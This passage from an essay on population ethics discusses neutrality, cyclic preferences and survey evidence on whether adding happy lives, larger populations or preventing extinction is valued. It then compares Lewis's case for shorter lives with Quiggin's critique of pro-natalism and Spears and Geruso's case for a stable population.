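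Others let the ranking depend on which outcomes are available. Lewis's *How much life does a man need?* describes a proposal by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that adds up wellbeing but subtracts whatever each person loses compared with the best life she could have had. If only outcomes 1 and 2 are possible, outcome 2 is better, by 80 to 50. If outcome 3 is also possible, Ada loses 50 in outcome 2, so its score falls to 30 and it becomes worse than outcome 1, in which she isn't born. People may think this way about parents who could easily have given their child a much better life. But the proposal breaks the rule that a third option shouldn't change the ranking of two others, and people in the experiments on mistakes tended to correct their choices when they broke that rule.

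Neutrality can also produce the kind of circle that a money pump exploits. Lewis gives an example in which we judge each change only by its effect on people who exist both before and after it:

- World X contains Dan at 2 and Eve at 1.
- World Y contains Eve at 2 and Fay at 1.
- World Z contains Fay at 2 and Dan at 1.

Y is better than X because Eve gains, Z is better than Y because Fay gains, and X is better than Z because Dan gains. This ranking is circular, so no utility function can represent it. Anyone who wants coherent preferences over populations therefore has to care about possible people in some way, but they don't have to accept the total view.

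### Do people think happy lives are worth adding?

Most people do not seem to share the Asymmetry. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated whether adding one person would make this world better or worse, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants therefore thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. A second experiment with 369 people found the same symmetry whether the world was empty or already contained 10 billion people.

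In both experiments, the happy person was much happier than everyone else, so adding her raised both average and total happiness. The answers therefore count against neutrality but do not favour the total view over the average view.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked about a more familiar situation, a couple with two children deciding whether to have a third. Nearly three-quarters of American respondents said that an especially happy life would be a moral reason to have the child and an especially unhappy one a reason not to. In a follow-up, respondents were more likely to see a reason to have the child if its life would be a 9 out of 10 than if it would be a 7. Spears asked only about reasons, so these respondents could still agree with Narveson that the couple have no duty to have the child.

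### How many people are enough?

People are less enthusiastic about additional lives when they choose between whole populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to compare civilisations of equally happy people, and told them that overcrowding and shortages would not be a problem. On average they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. Some participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments, which may explain part of the result. A maximiser who accepted the instructions would always have chosen the larger civilisation.

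Another 213 people compared 1,000 people at the highest possible happiness, 100, with larger but less happy populations. They preferred 100,000 people at 90, were roughly indifferent when the larger group was at 70, and preferred the 1,000 when the larger group was at 50, even if it had a billion people. On the total view, a billion people at 50 are 500,000 times as good as 1,000 at 100.

Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, likewise found that people value both the number of lives and their quality. On average, respondents were more likely to choose a population when it was larger. In one of his surveys, described by Caviola and colleagues, 46 per cent thought that more than 10 billion people with excellent lives would be better than 10 billion. Only 35 per cent thought so when the lives were good, and 69 per cent preferred the smaller population when the lives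 were bad. Here too, some respondents mentioned overpopulation in their comments.

A utility function could combine population size and average happiness, for instance by giving each extra person less weight as the population grows. But people's answers are not consistent enough to fit such a function well. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 482 people considered adding 1,000 moderately happy or unhappy people to 1,000 extremely happy or unhappy ones. Many said it would be bad for new unhappy people to exist, even if they were less unhappy than average. Yet participants tended to prefer a world of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the 1,000 at −100.

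Asking people to think carefully moved their answers towards the total view, perhaps because many had found averages easier to compare. In a separate experiment, about 87 per cent of people worked out a population's average happiness correctly, but only about 30 per cent worked out the total. People's first answers may therefore be poor evidence of what they would value once they understood the question, but those who thought carefully still did not choose as total utilitarians would.

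### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, using hypothetical catastrophes that killed 80 or 100 per cent of the population. The table covers those who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best. It shows how many thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was a greater loss than the step from zero to 80.

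| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people infertile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term effects | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to focus on the victims and forget the future unless someone mentions it, much as groups in the Japanese experiments neglected later generations until a member spoke for them. But the last version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have cared about losing music and science, as Scheffler's account would predict, rather than about how many happy lives would be lost.

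A substantial minority of people do not think human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Across the samples, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within a century would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent that it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent that it would be good.

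The larger American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight public issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet the median respondent in the other American sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. With 8.3 billion people alive, that means more than 400 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in later centuries. Indifference to people who might never be born therefore cannot fully explain the low ranking.

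People may also not think about such risks by multiplying probabilities by losses. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues persuaded people to lower the probability at which they thought extinction should become the top priority. The median fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Most of those people then had less reason to rank extinction below other issues, but their priorities hardly changed.

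### Longer lives or more lives?

If the world can support only a limited number of years of life, longer lives leave room for fewer people. If every year is equally good, then on the total view, 50 people who live to 160 are as good as 100 who live to 80. On the average view, the longer lives are better if we average wellbeing over whole lifetimes.

Lewis argues for having more people with shorter lives rather than fewer with longer ones. He gives extra weight to benefits for people who have less, and he counts wellbeing over a whole life. So 80 more years do more good as a new person's life than as extra time for someone who has already lived 80. For example, if a life's value is the square root of its length in years, two lives of 80 years have a total value of 17.9, while one of 160 years has a value of 12.6. He concludes that extending lives far beyond their present length would be immoral.

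The square-root formula has an obvious problem, which is that 160 lives of one year each would score 160. Lewis discusses this and tries to find the best length for a life, which he thinks is plausibly shorter than our natural lifespan. A one-year life contains no friendship, work or adult love, so its value cannot follow the formula. The best length then depends largely on how quickly a life becomes more valuable in its first few decades, and people disagree about that.

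His argument also assumes that longer lives replace new ones. This might be true in the very long run, since the universe has finite resources, but it is hardly true in a country with a shrinking population, where someone who lives to 120 does not stop anyone from having a child. The survey respondents who wanted to live a little past 90 were not choosing between their own extra years and someone else's existence.

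### Should the population stop falling?

In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue for a stable population, not the largest possible one. They argue that people benefit one another, because a larger population produces more ideas and spreads the cost of things like vaccines among more users. They also think it is better for more good lives to exist. They doubt that depopulation would do much for the climate, since the world has to cut emissions within decades and the population will fall too slowly to help. They do not want governments to force anyone to have children.

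The economist John Quiggin rejects the idea that possible people give us a reason to have more children. In his blog post *Utilitarianism* (John Q, 2026), part of a critique of pro-natalism (the view that society should encourage births), he blames the philosopher Henry Sidgwick for this idea. Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness was as large as possible. Earlier utilitarians, such as John Stuart Mill, had supported smaller families, and Francis Place had published advice on contraception in the 1820s at some legal risk. Quiggin thinks they were right to count the children people actually have and leave out hypothetical ones.

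In the discussion below the post, Quiggin applies this to a family. Parents should ask whether they would be a happier family with or without another child. The child counts equally with everyone else, but only if they have it. Suppose a family of four each have a happiness level of 80, and a third child would also be at 80 but would lower the others to 78. If a happier family means one with a higher average, the parents should not have the child, because the average would fall from 80 to 78.4. The total would rise from 320 to 392, so a total utilitarian would see a strong reason to have the child.

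The philosopher Chris Bertram objected that Quiggin cannot neatly separate actual children from hypothetical ones, because policies affect which children are born. A child allowance introduced this year will help some children who would have existed anyway and others who exist only because of it. Quiggin's rule might still work for a couple deciding about one child, but it is less clear how a government should apply it to the allowance. If he relies on averages to compare the results, he also faces the problems of the average view.

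Quiggin's criticism is stronger against a duty to have as many happy descendants as possible than against a preference for a stable population. Much of Spears and Geruso's case concerns benefits to people who will exist anyway, so someone who gives no weight to hypothetical children can still accept that part. She would then want to know whether a smaller population would produce fewer useful ideas, or whether better education and machines could make up the difference.
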